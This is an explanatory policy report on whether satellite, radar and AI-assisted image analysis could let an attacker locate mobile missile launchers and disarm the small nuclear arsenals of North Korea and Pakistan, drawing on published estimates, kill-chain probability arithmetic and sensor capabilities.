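# AI-enabled tracking of mobile missiles and the survivability of small nuclear arsenals

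## What makes a small nuclear arsenal survivable?

A nuclear arsenal is survivable if enough of its weapons, and the means to order their use, would remain after an enemy's attack. The United States and Russia rely on large numbers of weapons and on submarines at sea. North Korea and Pakistan have far fewer warheads and depend mainly on truck-mounted missiles that leave their garrisons and tunnels and disperse in a crisis. These missiles are safe as long as an enemy cannot find them. Satellites, drones and radio interception now collect more data than human analysts can go through, but software can search it, so a well-equipped attacker might be able to find most or all of the launchers in a small arsenal and destroy them before they fire.

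Strategists call retaliation by the surviving forces a *second strike*. Albert Wohlstetter set out the idea in 1958, in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He argued that deterrence needs "a capability to strike second", and that matching the enemy's bombers and rockets is not enough, because one outdated atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft might wreck many modern weapons on the ground.

A *counterforce* attack targets an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. The attacker may hope to destroy everything in a disarming strike, or may settle for *damage limitation*, which means destroying enough weapons to make the retaliation meaningfully less terrible. Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, a study of American nuclear policy towards China, strictly distinguish damage limitation from deterrence. A state deters by threatening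 retaliation, whereas it limits damage by destroying weapons it expects the enemy to use anyway, usually because a war has begun or seems about to.

### Hardening, hiding, moving and numbers

Hardening means putting a missile under concrete or rock. For most of the Cold War a silo gave good protection, because long-range missiles were not accurate enough to land close to it. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance now, because of better guidance and better knowledge of the submarine's position. Those figures come from unclassified models, but the trend is hard to dispute. A state with a few silos can no longer expect much protection from hardening alone.

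Hiding nuclear weapons helps protect them because even an accurate attacking weapon needs a known location to aim at. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, argues in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013) that concealment keeps some weapons out of the attacker's sight and leaves the attacker's leaders unsure how many they have missed, so even imperfect concealment deters to some degree. Tunnels hide missiles and shield them from attack, but an attacker who cannot reach the missiles may still collapse the entrances and trap them inside.

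A mobile missile launcher can survive being located if it moves before an attack arrives. *The Case for Mobile ICBMs*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argued for American mobile missiles in 1988 on the grounds that even if Soviet commanders knew where every launcher was when they fired, they could not count on it still being there when their warheads landed 30 to 40 minutes later. An attacker's crude alternative is to barrage the whole area the launcher could have reached. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) estimates that this takes up to a dozen nuclear warheads against a launcher confined to a single road, and at least several dozen if the launcher can choose among roads or leave them.

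Finally, a large arsenal makes up for weaknesses in the other factors. A state with thousands of warheads can lose nearly all of them and still retaliate. Wu lists four ways a state can be certain of retaliating even after a surprise attack: a very large arsenal, very quiet submarines with at least one always at sea, silo missiles ready to fire on warning, and mobile missiles that keep moving at random. He considers the last very hard to do in practice. Weaker states usually keep their launchers in garrison until a crisis, so they can't be certain of retaliating.

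### The working cycle of a mobile missile

The main vehicle in a mobile missile force is the transporter-erector-launcher (TEL), a heavy truck that carries, raises and fires a missile. Its exposure varies a good deal over its working cycle. Most public detail concerns China, whose practice Glaser and Fetter, and also Wu, reconstructed from open sources in the 2010s.

In peacetime the Chinese launchers and missiles sat in garrisons or underground facilities, with the warheads stored separately. This guards against accidents and unauthorised launches, but an attacker who strikes without warning needs to know only where the sites are. On alert, the warheads had to travel to the missiles by road or rail, in special vehicles with armed escorts that an observer could probably recognise. The launchers then had to drive out, perhaps over a bridge or through a tunnel that an attacker could block.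 Fetter and Sankaran point out that an enemy does not need to track launchers continuously to take advantage of this moment. Seeing the preparations may convince it that it has a last chance to strike. A government therefore risks signalling that it expects nuclear war if it disperses the force early, and losing the force in its garrisons if it waits.

Once dispersed, a launcher spends most of its time hidden in a tunnel or under camouflage. Chinese crews stopped and covered their vehicles when they received warning of a satellite overhead. To fire, the launcher moves with support vehicles to a launch site, where the crew raises and aims the missile. A unit with the DF-21, a Chinese medium-range missile, had six vehicles: the launcher and trucks for fire control, power, power distribution, aiming and inspection. Wu held that Chinese crews could launch missiles only from pre-surveyed sites,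 so an enemy could prevent launches by destroying every such site, even without finding the missiles. Glaser and Fetter thought satellite navigation had probably removed that limit, though crews would need some extra time to prepare.

Launching a missile reveals the launcher's position because infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust. The crew then has to drive off and hide again, and perhaps reload. An attacker who destroys the launcher at this stage prevents only later launches.

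Solid fuel shortens the launcher's stop before firing, which is the most dangerous part of its cycle. A shorter stop leaves an attacker less time to notice the launcher, decide to strike and get a weapon there. The manufacturer casts solid propellant into the missile, so it travels already fuelled. A liquid-fuelled missile generally needs propellant trucks in its convoy, and if the crew fuels it in the field, the convoy must stand still during fuelling. Some liquid propellants also can't stay in the missile for long. The DF-2, an early Chinese missile that used liquid oxygen, had to fly within hours of fuelling. The solid-fuelled DF-31A, a Chinese intercontinental missile, reportedly takes less than thirty minutes to prepare.

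### The kill chain

Military planners call the steps from finding a target to destroying it and confirming the result a *kill chain*. Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education, has published one version with five steps (find, decide, reach, hit, kill) and notes that failure at any step defeats the attack. For a mobile launcher, the steps can be summarised as locating a candidate vehicle, identifying it as a launcher, tracking it, reaching it with a weapon and destroying it. Unlike the other steps, tracking must be continuous. An attacker who loses the target must return to an earlier step, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

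*Probabilistic Models for Military Kill Chains* treats each step as a random variable that either succeeds or fails. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then the product of the chances of the steps, each taken on the condition that the earlier ones have worked. Five steps at 90% each give

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59,

or 59%. To reach 90% for the whole chain, an attacker needs about 98% at every step. This is why a great improvement in one step, say in recognising launchers in satellite images, may do little for the result if another step stays poor. Second attempts help. Two independent tries at 59% succeed at least once 83% of the time, but in a disarming strike the launcher may fire before the second try.

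### The disarming arithmetic

To disarm a country, an attacker must destroy all of its launchers. If the country has *n* launchers and the attacker destroys each with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is *p*ⁿ and the expected number of survivors is *n*(1 − *p*).

| Chance of destroying each launcher | 20 launchers: chance that none survives | 20 launchers: expected survivors | 50 launchers: chance that none survives | 50 launchers: expected survivors |
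|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 2 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 95% | 36% | 1 | 8% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 | 61% | 0.5 |

With a 90% chance of destroying each mobile launcher, which would be a remarkable military performance, an attack on 20 launchers would leave two on average and destroy all of them only about one time in eight. With the 59% chance from the five-step chain, about eight would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 20 would be roughly 1 in 38,000. Fixed targets are more vulnerable. Glaser and Fetter estimate a 55% to 95% chance that an American first strike would destroy all of China's roughly 20 silo missiles, assuming that American intelligence had found every silo. By the same formula, those odds correspond to a 97% to 99.7% chance of destroying each silo.

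That assumption about intelligence matters a great deal, as American officials found in October 1962, when they considered bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba. They assumed there were about 48 missiles on the island but had located only about 30, according to the *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), which Teaching American History reproduces. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Kennedy that the best he could offer was to "destroy 90% of the known missiles". That would have left about 21 missiles, three of the known ones and all 18 of the others, although the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought that only 8 to 12 of the missiles in Cuba were operational at the time.

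The CIA's director recorded the same advice differently. McCone (1962), in *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense*, wrote that the military could not give absolute assurance of destroying all the missiles and indicated "a 90 per cent probability". The two versions sound alike but imply very different odds. A 90% chance of destroying each of 30 missiles, if independent, gives a 4% chance of destroying them all, whereas a 90% chance of destroying them all requires a 99.6% chance against each. We can't conclude that this arithmetic stopped the air strike, because there were other objections to it. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, opposed the strike because it would resemble Pearl Harbor and could lead to general nuclear war.

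The formula also assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', but launchers in a small arsenal have too much in common for that. Several may share a tunnel, so that one blocked entrance traps them all. They probably use the same model of truck and the same radio procedures, and the attacker searches for them with the same software. Fetter and Sankaran note that a state may not practise its full set of countermeasures in peacetime. If the state first used some of them in war, tracking software that had worked well for years might lose most of the launchers at once.

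Suppose there is a 90% chance that the attacker's intelligence is sound, in which case he destroys each of 20 launchers with probability 99%, and a 10% chance that it is badly wrong, in which case the probability is only 9%. The average is still 90% per launcher, and the expected number of survivors is still two. But the chance of destroying all 20 is now about 74%, compared with 12% if the outcomes were independent, and one time in ten about 18 launchers survive. In general, when *p* itself is uncertain, the chance that none survives is the average of *p*ⁿ, which is never lower than the *n*th power of the average *p*. Correlation thus makes complete success more likely but failure much worse, and an attacker cannot easily tell beforehand which he will get.

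Retaliation also requires that someone with authority is alive to give the order, that the order reaches a surviving launcher, and that the missile works and gets past any defences. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* argued early on that the system of control must itself survive the attack it is supposed to deter. If each surviving launcher has only an even chance of delivering its warhead, an attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each of 20 launchers has a 36% chance of escaping retaliation, compared with 12% if every surviving launcher delivers.

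### How many survivors are enough to deter?

A small number of launchers is easier for an attacker to deal with, as the table shows, and Lieber and Press warn for this reason that further cuts in nuclear arsenals could be destabilising. But a state may not need many surviving weapons to deter an attack. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that real political leaders would see in advance that a decision bringing one hydrogen bomb on one of their own cities was a catastrophic blunder, and that "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history" (quoted in Glaser and Fetter). Advocates of minimal nuclear deterrence, whose proposals SIPRI (2022) reviewed, relied on much the same belief when they called for deep cuts in the American and Russian arsenals.

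On this view, deterrence depends on the attacker's doubt that a first strike would destroy every weapon. The political scientist Devin Hagerty called this *first strike uncertainty*, and Wu defines it as the probability that the attacker will suffer retaliation. In the simple model, that probability is 1 − *p*ⁿ, or 88% if the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each of 20 launchers. Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, thought 5% credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter the Soviet Union. He was referring to willingness to retaliate, not to surviving weapons, but if the same 5% applied here, an attacker would need a better than 99.7% chance of destroying each of the 20 launchers before he felt free to strike.

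There is evidence that doubt can also be too small to deter. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and had missiles in service by the end of 1966, yet the Soviet Union threatened it with nuclear attack in 1969. Wu (2020) writes in *Living with Uncertainty* that the United States and the Soviet Union began to credit China with some ability to retaliate only after it deployed the DF-3, a longer-range mobile missile, and that China's leaders did not feel confident until the mid-1980s. Wu modelled Soviet and American strikes on China for 1984, 2000 and 2010 and found its retaliation "far from assured" in all three years. He infers that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. China's restraint in building weapons supports this inference. The absence of an attack is weaker evidence, because China's enemies may not have wanted to attack.

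The threshold probably also changes in a crisis. In peacetime, the prospect of losing one city is enough to deter a leader from attacking. But a leader who believes the other side is about to launch faces a choice, as Glaser and Fetter put it, "between possibly suffering a first strike and definitely suffering a second strike". Attacking to cut the retaliation from twenty warheads to two may then seem worthwhile, even though two would have deterred him a month earlier. Glaser and Fetter still advise the United States not to seek such a damage-limitation capability against China, partly because they expect well-handled mobile missiles to survive. Green and Long replied in 2017 that damage limitation is technically far more plausible than Glaser and Fetter had argued. Both pairs were considering a China that could keep adding missiles and countermeasures over a long arms race. A poorer state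 with fewer launchers would find that harder, and North Korea also has much less land in which to hide them.

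## How do North Korea and Pakistan protect their launchers?

North Korea and Pakistan both rely on dispersing their launchers in a crisis, but they differ in how many vehicles an attacker would have to find, what those vehicles carry and how much room there is to hide them. Neither government publishes the size of its arsenal, so all figures are outside estimates, and those for North Korea are much less reliable.

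### Warheads

The usual starting point is the Nuclear Notebook, a series of estimates from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group in Washington. Its latest edition on Pakistan, *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the country has about 170 warheads. Kristensen and colleagues are less confident in this figure than in their figures for most other nuclear states. Pakistan's weapon-grade uranium and plutonium would in theory be enough for 308 to 569 simple warheads, but the country probably keeps some material in reserve, and it has too few launchers for several hundred weapons. Kristensen and colleagues think the stockpile grows by perhaps 5 to 10 warheads a year, which is hard to reconcile with their total, unchanged since 2023.

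*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, also gives 170 for January 2026, but the same people lead both projects, so the two figures are not independent.

Kristensen and Korda estimate that North Korea has about 60 assembled warheads and enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes) for at least 90. Two years earlier, the Federation of American Scientists' *North Korean Nuclear Weapons, 2024* (2024) put the numbers at around 50 and "up to 90". Most of the doubt concerns uranium. The SIPRI yearbook estimates that North Korea may have had 330 to 1,860 kg of highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025, enough for 13 to 74 bombs by the common rule of thumb of 25 kg each. A researcher at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses in Seoul gives a much higher estimate of 130 to 150 warheads, according to Asia News Network's *North Korea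 may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*. The total is probably rising. 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) describes a new enrichment plant and accepts that capacity to make weapons-grade material doubled between 2021 and 2025.

### Launchers

Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 show how much more outsiders know about Pakistan's launchers.

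| Country | Missiles | Fuel | Launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Nasr, Abdali, Ghaznavi, Shaheen-I (short range) | Solid | 66 |
| Pakistan | Shaheen-II (medium range) | Solid | 24 |
| Pakistan | Ghauri (medium range) | Liquid | 24 |
| Pakistan | Babur (cruise missile) | Not given | 12 |
| North Korea | Scud types (short range) | Liquid | About 50, uncertain |
| North Korea | Nodong (medium range) | Liquid | More than 100 |
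| North Korea | Hwasong-11 family (short range) | Solid | No estimate |
| North Korea | Pukguksong-2 (medium range) | Solid | No estimate |
| North Korea | Hwasong-9 and -12 (medium and intermediate range) | Liquid | No estimate |
| North Korea | Hwasong-15 and -17 (intercontinental) | Liquid | No estimate |
| North Korea | Hwasong-18 and -19 (intercontinental) | Solid | No estimate |
| North Korea | Hwasal-1 and -2 (cruise missiles) | Not given | No estimate |

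The figure of 126 launchers for Pakistan is less exact than it looks. Kristensen and Korda assume one warhead for each launcher. For the Ghauri and the Shaheen-II, the US Air Force's intelligence centre has said only that there are "fewer than 50" launchers of each. All of Pakistan's launchers are probably *dual-capable*, meaning they can fire either nuclear or conventional missiles, so some of the 126 may have no nuclear role.

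The largest published figure for North Korea's launchers comes from state media, which reported that Kim Jong Un presided over the delivery of 250 new launchers to frontline units in August 2024 (ABC News, *North Korean leader marks the delivery of 250 nuclear-capable missile launchers*). Experts quoted in The Korea Times' *N. Korea's 250 new missile launchers could overwhelm South's defense* (2024) calculated that these could in theory fire up to 1,000 short-range missiles at once. North Korea has far too few nuclear warheads to arm that many missiles, and 38 North expects the planned growth in missile production, to 2.5 times present capacity within five years, to go mostly to conventional weapons.

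Extra launchers protect the armed ones as long as the attacker can't tell them apart. Suppose North Korea put 60 warheads on 60 of 400 similar launchers. An attacker who knew which launchers were armed would have to find only those 60, but one who didn't know could destroy 360 of the 400 and still leave six armed launchers on average. This protection is weaker for the missiles that matter most to the United States, because North Korea has far fewer intercontinental launchers than short-range ones, and they look nothing like the rest. Kristensen and Korda also find no public evidence that North Korea has an operational warhead for an intercontinental missile.

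### How North Korea hides its missiles

North Korea has been moving from liquid to solid fuel, which shortens the stop before firing. Most of the short-range missiles it has tested since 2019 burn solid fuel, and so do its newest intercontinental missiles. Solid fuel is still new at the longest ranges. North Korea first displayed the solid-fuel Hwasong-18 in 2023, its successor had flown only once by January 2026, and the newer Hwasong-20 had not flown. In 2021, state media announced that the country's liquid-fuelled missiles would move to sealed canisters filled at the factory, which would remove the fuelling stop.

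North Korea obtained at least six eight-axle Chinese vehicles, ostensibly for hauling timber, and turned them into launchers for intercontinental missiles. No more than six ever appeared together, so a shortage of vehicles may have limited how many of these missiles it could disperse. In 2020 it paraded an eleven-axle launcher that it had apparently built itself. It has since moved production of smaller launchers into ordinary-looking factories. Zwirko (2026), in *North Korean truck plant exposed as missile launcher factory*, found that a plant Kim had presented as a maker of cargo trucks was building a modular launcher for short-range nuclear missiles and rocket artillery, and identified a second launcher factory. According to 38 North, North Korea first reported firing both kinds of weapon from one such vehicle in May 2026. Someone who spots one of these launchers therefore cannot assume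 that it carries a missile, let alone a nuclear one.

North Korea's mountains provide narrow valleys and rock for tunnels where launchers can be hidden, but they also limit where launchers can go. Paved roads are rare, and the heavy wheeled vehicles that carry intercontinental missiles need good ones, so the largest missiles have the fewest routes. Tracked launchers, which North Korea has built for the Pukguksong-2 and some short-range missiles, can leave the road.

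In September 2021 North Korea also fired short-range ballistic missiles from a train that state media said belonged to a new "Railway Mobile Missile Regiment". The rail network is extensive and runs through the mountains, so a missile train has many places to wait, and from above it may be hard to tell from a goods train. But it can't leave the track, so an attacker who knew which line it was on might be able to strand it with a conventional strike on a bridge or a tunnel mouth.

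When its missile force is off the roads and railways, North Korea keeps it in bases that the government has never acknowledged. In 2024, *Undeclared North Korea*, a series by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, counted about 15 to 20 "operational or abandoned" missile operating bases. In 2025, CSIS gave the same number for a broader group that included maintenance, missile storage and warhead storage facilities. The number of working bases may therefore be well below 15. CSIS believes one base houses six to nine intercontinental missiles with their launchers, according to AFP's *North Korea has 'undeclared' ICBM base near China border* (2025). Another has hardened buildings that a launcher can drive through, so that crews can check a missile under cover.

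These bases are in use, and Bermudez, Cha and Jun (2024), three of the CSIS analysts, saw changes at most of them over five years, some significant. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) concludes in its *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* that North Korea is also dispersing its nuclear forces to keep them ready. If that is right, the assumption that the missiles stay at a few bases in peacetime is becoming less reliable.

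Moving some weapons to sea would take them away from the bases. This year North Korea has fired missiles from warships and, by its own account, from submarines. Yi (2026) notes in *North Korea's diversifying missile arsenal complicates South's defense* that nobody has verified the country's claims about what these weapons can do. Kristensen and Korda do not think any of its submarine-launched ballistic missiles is operational.

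### Pakistan's garrisons and separated warheads

Pakistan keeps its launchers at army garrisons, in long garages inside separate fenced areas. Kristensen and colleagues describe at least six garrisons that may have a nuclear role, but elsewhere in the same study they say there are possibly eight or nine. By the higher count, four or five near the Indian border hold short-range systems and three or four further inland hold medium-range ones. Several garrisons have reinforced bunkers or underground chambers near the garages, connected by covered ramps to halls where crews could load weapons onto launchers. One complex has at least ten entrances leading into a hillside. The covered ramps would hide a weapon from satellites while crews moved it from storage to a launcher, though they would be equally useful for conventional missiles.

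Pakistan is a long country with little depth, and India lies along its whole eastern side. Three of the six garrisons are within 150 km of the border. More than half of Pakistan's launchers carry short-range ballistic missiles, which must move even closer to India to reach their targets. The Nasr, a battlefield missile for use against invading troops, flies only 70 km, and the Ghaznavi cannot reach Delhi from anywhere in Pakistan. The longer-range Shaheen-III, still under development, could stay further back, since it could cover mainland India from most of Pakistan south of Islamabad. But Pakistan chose its range of 2,750 km partly to reach Indian islands far out in the Indian Ocean, and crews would have to drive back to the eastern edge of the country to hit those.

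Pakistan does not keep warheads on its missiles in peacetime. Kristensen and Korda state that it stores the warheads in separate facilities. Samar Mubarik Mund, a former director of the organisation that develops the missiles, said in 2013 that Pakistan assembled a warhead "only at the eleventh hour" and otherwise kept it in three or four parts at three or four places. His account is old, and nobody outside the programme can check it. It is also hard to reconcile with the Nasr, a missile that Pakistan's military calls a "quick response system".

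Storing weapons in parts protects well against theft, but if Mund's account still holds, it may make the arsenal easier to disarm. A weapon is usable only if all its parts survive and can be brought together. If each store had an 80% chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others, all the parts of a warhead split among four stores would survive only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), compared with 80% for a complete warhead in one store. Spare parts held elsewhere would improve the odds. Assembling weapons in a crisis would also put several convoys on the road before any launcher was ready to fire.

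Pakistan can also deliver nuclear weapons by aircraft, but these too depend on vulnerable fixed bases. Kristensen and Korda assign 36 warheads to ageing Mirage fighters, which operate from two air bases. Pakistan may also have given its F-16s a nuclear role, but Kristensen and colleagues consider the evidence too weak to count them. Any bombs for the F-16s are probably stored underground away from the runways, so Pakistan would have to move the bombs to the aircraft or fly the aircraft to bases near the bombs. In May 2025 Indian conventional missiles struck several Pakistani air and missile bases that outside analysts associate with nuclear missions. India denied aiming at a suspected underground weapons store, and both governments worked to keep the fighting conventional, but the strikes showed that India can easily hit such bases.

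Pakistan is slowly working towards a submarine-based nuclear force, which would give it the survivable reserve that garrisons and airfields do not. It announced two tests of the Babur-3, in 2017 and 2018, and has announced none since. The Babur-3 is a submarine-launched cruise missile with a range of 450 km. Eight submarines on order from China might eventually carry it, but Kristensen and Korda do not expect the missile to enter service before 2027.

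### How analysts find the sites

These descriptions of bases rest mainly on commercial satellite images. Analysts look for a combination of features that an ordinary barracks lacks: garages long enough for missile launchers, a second fence inside the outer one, earth banks around a loading hall, and an approach road with wide turns. They also look for vehicles in the open, whose axles they can count and whose outlines they can compare with photographs from parades and test launches. A Babur launcher has five axles and a Shaheen-II launcher has six. The Ghaznavi and the Shaheen-I use similar four-axle trucks, so counting axles does not distinguish them.

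Old images are often more useful than new ones, because builders can't hide an underground chamber while the hole is open. Archived images of one Pakistani garrison show the construction of a chamber with two cross-shaped halls, which now lies beneath the launcher garages. CSIS went back to a 2002 image for the drive-through buildings at the North Korean base. Documents help too. After the fighting in May 2025, Pakistan's air force and military engineers advertised repair contracts that revealed which bases were damaged.

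Analysts can identify a launcher in the open with fair confidence, but they are much less sure what a site is for. Kristensen and colleagues say the greatest difficulty is the lack of reliable data to check the images against, especially on whether a base has a nuclear role, a conventional one or both. A bunker looks the same from above whether it holds nuclear warheads, conventional ones or nothing. Garage space is also an unreliable guide to the number of launchers. One Pakistani garrison has room for about 50 vehicles, equal to 40% of the country's estimated launchers, but some of the spaces are probably for support trucks. Another garrison has an unusual layout and may serve mainly for training.

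Images also can't show how many bases the analysts have missed. An attacker's intelligence service has better satellites, intercepted messages and perhaps informants, so it knows of at least as many bases as the public analysts do. But it can't be sure its own count is complete, just as American officials couldn't be sure of theirs in Cuba in 1962.

### What a searcher must find

In peacetime, an attacker would have few places to look for Pakistan's launchers. If all 126 were in six to nine garrisons, each would hold 14 to 21 on average, most of them apparently in above-ground garages that conventional missiles could destroy. But this concentration also makes intelligence errors more serious. If there were nine garrisons with 14 launchers each and the attacker knew of only eight, even a perfect attack on those eight would leave 14 launchers untouched. The attacker might instead target the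 warheads, without which the launchers pose no nuclear threat, but outsiders know less about where Pakistan keeps its warheads than about where it keeps its launchers.

North Korea has perhaps twice as many known missile sites as Pakistan, in a country about one-seventh the size. An attacker who wants to trap missiles inside a North Korean base must find every tunnel entrance as well as the base itself. How North Korea stores its warheads is mostly guesswork. CSIS lists warhead storage among the country's undeclared facilities, which suggests that at least some warheads are kept apart from their missiles, but this does not show that North Korea follows Pakistan's practice of separate storage across its whole force.

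Once launchers disperse, an attacker must target vehicles instead of sites. In Pakistan, it would need to find up to 126 launchers, their support vehicles and the convoys bringing warheads to them, across a large country with a good deal of ordinary traffic. The Nasr launchers would be the easiest to look for, because they must come within 70 km of their targets. North Korea could have several hundred launchers, most with conventional missiles or none, moving between tunnels on a sparse road network. South Korea would have to worry about nearly all of them. If the United States aimed to protect its own cities, it could concentrate on the few very large vehicles that carry intercontinental missiles, which can use the fewest roads.

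## What can satellites, aircraft, drones and radio interception see?

An attacker needs several kinds of sensor to find these vehicles, because each works only part of the time or detects only some targets. Cameras identify vehicles well but need daylight and a clear sky. Radar works at night and through cloud, though its images are harder to read. Moving-target radar detects vehicles on the road but loses them when they stop, and radio interception finds only crews who transmit. No satellite or aircraft can see a launcher parked deep in a tunnel.

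### Optical satellites

Satellite photographs have become cheaper and sharper. Fetter and Sankaran compare the French SPOT satellites, launched from 1986 to 1993, with the SkySats of the American company Planet. A SPOT satellite cost $200 million to build and had a resolution of 10 metres, whereas a SkySat costs less than $5 million and has a resolution of half a metre. A launcher 20 metres long would be two pixels long in the older images and 40 in the newer ones, which is enough to show its shape. The 21 SkySats photograph a given place six times a day on average, and Planet plans up to 30 visits a day at a resolution of 0.3 metres. The company also has more than 150 shoebox-sized satellites that photograph the whole Earth daily at a resolution of 4 metres, which is enough to notice a new road but not to identify a truck.

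Extra optical satellites don't help when it is dark or overcast. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a camera in orbit can see the ground about 30% of the time over land, and much less in some places and seasons. They checked hourly weather records for four American nuclear bases in 2021. All four were visible at once less than 1% of the time, and three of the four less than 10%. They conclude that even continuous optical coverage should not seriously threaten a nuclear force.

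That conclusion is more convincing for a large country than for a small one. A single spell of clear weather can cover all of North Korea, and an attacker who chooses the day of the strike can wait for it. But missile crews can avoid most cameras by driving only at night or under cloud. Infrared cameras can detect a warm engine in the dark, but not through cloud.

A roof also blocks a camera's view, but not from every angle. North Korea put up an awning over the berth of its experimental missile submarine at the Sinpo naval base. According to 38 North's *SAR Imagery Reveals the Presence of Concealed Submarine*, the awning hid the berth in a December 2019 photograph, but a photograph taken from a different angle two weeks later showed the submarine underneath.

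### Imaging radar

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out pulses and times their echoes, which gives the distance to each patch of ground. It separates patches at the same distance by their Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency caused by relative motion. Ground ahead of the satellite returns a slightly higher frequency than ground behind it. A computer combines the echoes from many pulses into an image as sharp as one from an antenna as long as the path the satellite flew while collecting them. SAR works in darkness and through ordinary cloud, but heavy rain or snow can spoil the image.

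The method works best on parked vehicles. The computer uses Doppler shifts to calculate position, so a moving truck appears blurred or in the wrong place, sometimes well off the road.

Imaging radar views the ground from the side. At Sinpo, a German radar satellite only 23.5 degrees above the horizon imaged the submarine beneath the awning. But the slanting view also makes tall objects seem to lean towards the satellite and slopes that face it look compressed, and ridges hide the ground behind them. At that angle, a ridge 500 metres high would hide a little over a kilometre of level ground. That could be the whole floor of a narrow Korean valley, hidden until a satellite passed on the other side.

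Sharper images cover less ground. The US Congressional Budget Office's *Alternatives for Military Space Radar* (2007) compared four possible satellite constellations, using North Korea as a test case. The last column below gives the share of the time a satellite could detect a truck moving at 5 metres per second (18 km/h), under cautious assumptions about signal processing.

| Constellation | Cost over 20 years (2007 dollars) | Area imaged per day at 1 m | Area imaged per day at 0.1 m | Slow truck detectable |
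|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 satellites, 40 m² antennas | $26–40 billion | 340,000 km² | 3,160 km² | 1% |
| 9 satellites, 40 m² antennas | $35–52 billion | 606,000 km² | 5,510 km² | 1–7% |
| 9 satellites, 100 m² antennas | $53–77 billion | 413,000 km² | 22,500 km² | 19% |
| 21 satellites, 40 m² antennas | $66–94 billion | 1,270,000 km² | 12,740 km² | 7% |

North Korea covers about 120,000 km². Nine satellites with the smaller antenna could image the whole country about five times a day at one-metre resolution, but less than 5% of it a day at ten-centimetre resolution. An attacker would have to search with the coarser images and save the sharper ones for places that looked suspicious.

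None of these constellations could watch North Korea continuously. A satellite in low orbit has the country in view for only about five minutes per pass, and the batteries in the study's designs could run the radar at full power for 30 minutes of each 105-minute orbit. A commander who asked for an image of a place in North Korea at one-metre resolution would wait an average of four minutes for a satellite to come into position if there were 21 satellites, and 26 minutes if there were five. A higher orbit would give longer views, but the area that a moving-target radar can survey falls with the square of the distance. To survey the same area, the radar would need 100 times as much power or antenna area at 10,000 km as at 1,000 km.

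Fetter and Sankaran estimated that the 21-satellite design could image a given area at one-metre resolution 20 to 40% of the time. Raising this to 75% would require 88 satellites, or 300 for a resolution of a tenth of a metre. Each extra satellite would cost roughly $1 billion, which made such a system far too expensive. Congress had already cancelled an earlier military space radar programme over its cost.

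Small commercial radar satellites cost much less than large ones, but the area surveyed per dollar has improved little, if at all. ICEYE, a Finnish company, had launched 18 of them by the time Fetter and Sankaran wrote. Each weighs 85 kg, costs $5–10 million and can resolve a quarter of a metre, but surveys only about a hundredth of the area that one of the Congressional Budget Office's satellites would cover. Matching one large satellite would take a hundred of them and cost $0.5–1 billion. The hundred could be spread out, though, which would shorten the gaps between visits. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small radars could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

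### Moving-target radar

Ground moving target indication (GMTI) looks for vehicles whose radar echoes have a different Doppler shift from those of the ground around them. This is much harder from orbit than from an aircraft because the satellite's speed spreads the ground echoes over a wide range of Doppler shifts.

A simple calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose a satellite passes over the ground at speed *V* and looks out to the side, using a radar of wavelength *λ* and an antenna of length *L*. Its beam is about *λ*/*L* radians wide. The satellite is moving towards the ground at the front edge of the beam and away from the ground at the back edge, so stationary ground seems to move at any speed up to

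*Vλ*/2*L*

in either direction. The Congressional Budget Office's smaller antenna was 16 metres long and worked at a wavelength of 3 cm, and its satellite would pass over the ground at about 6,700 metres per second. The formula then gives about 6 metres per second. A truck approaching the radar at 5 metres per second has the same Doppler shift as a patch of empty hillside in another part of the beam, and the hillside's echo is usually stronger. Engineers call these unwanted echoes *ground clutter*. The larger antenna, 25 metres long, reduces the figure to 4 metres per second, so the truck just stands out. If an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second carried the 16-metre antenna, the figure would be only 0.2.

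Software can remove some of the clutter by estimating what the echoes from bare ground should look like and subtracting them. If this worked as well as theory allows, the constellations in the study could detect a truck moving at 5 metres per second between 17% and 64% of the time, nearly as often as one moving twice as fast. On the cautious assumptions, the three constellations with smaller antennas would detect it only 1 to 7% of the time. The Congressional Budget Office had no data showing which assumption was more accurate. The technology has since improved. Fetter and Sankaran report that RADARSAT-2, a Canadian satellite, detected passenger cars moving at only 8 km/h, although this was a demonstration and not a search of a whole country.

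Two limits would remain even with perfect software. The radar measures only motion towards or away from itself, so a truck driving across its line of sight looks stationary. The operator sees only a moving dot on a map, so a launcher is hard to tell from a timber lorry. In the Congressional Budget Office's simulation, a radar with the smaller antenna tracked a single vehicle among similar ones for less than four minutes on average. Finding a launcher is easier after it fires, because the launch reveals its position, but a constellation would still need about 35 to 45 satellites for a 95% chance of locating it before it drove off.

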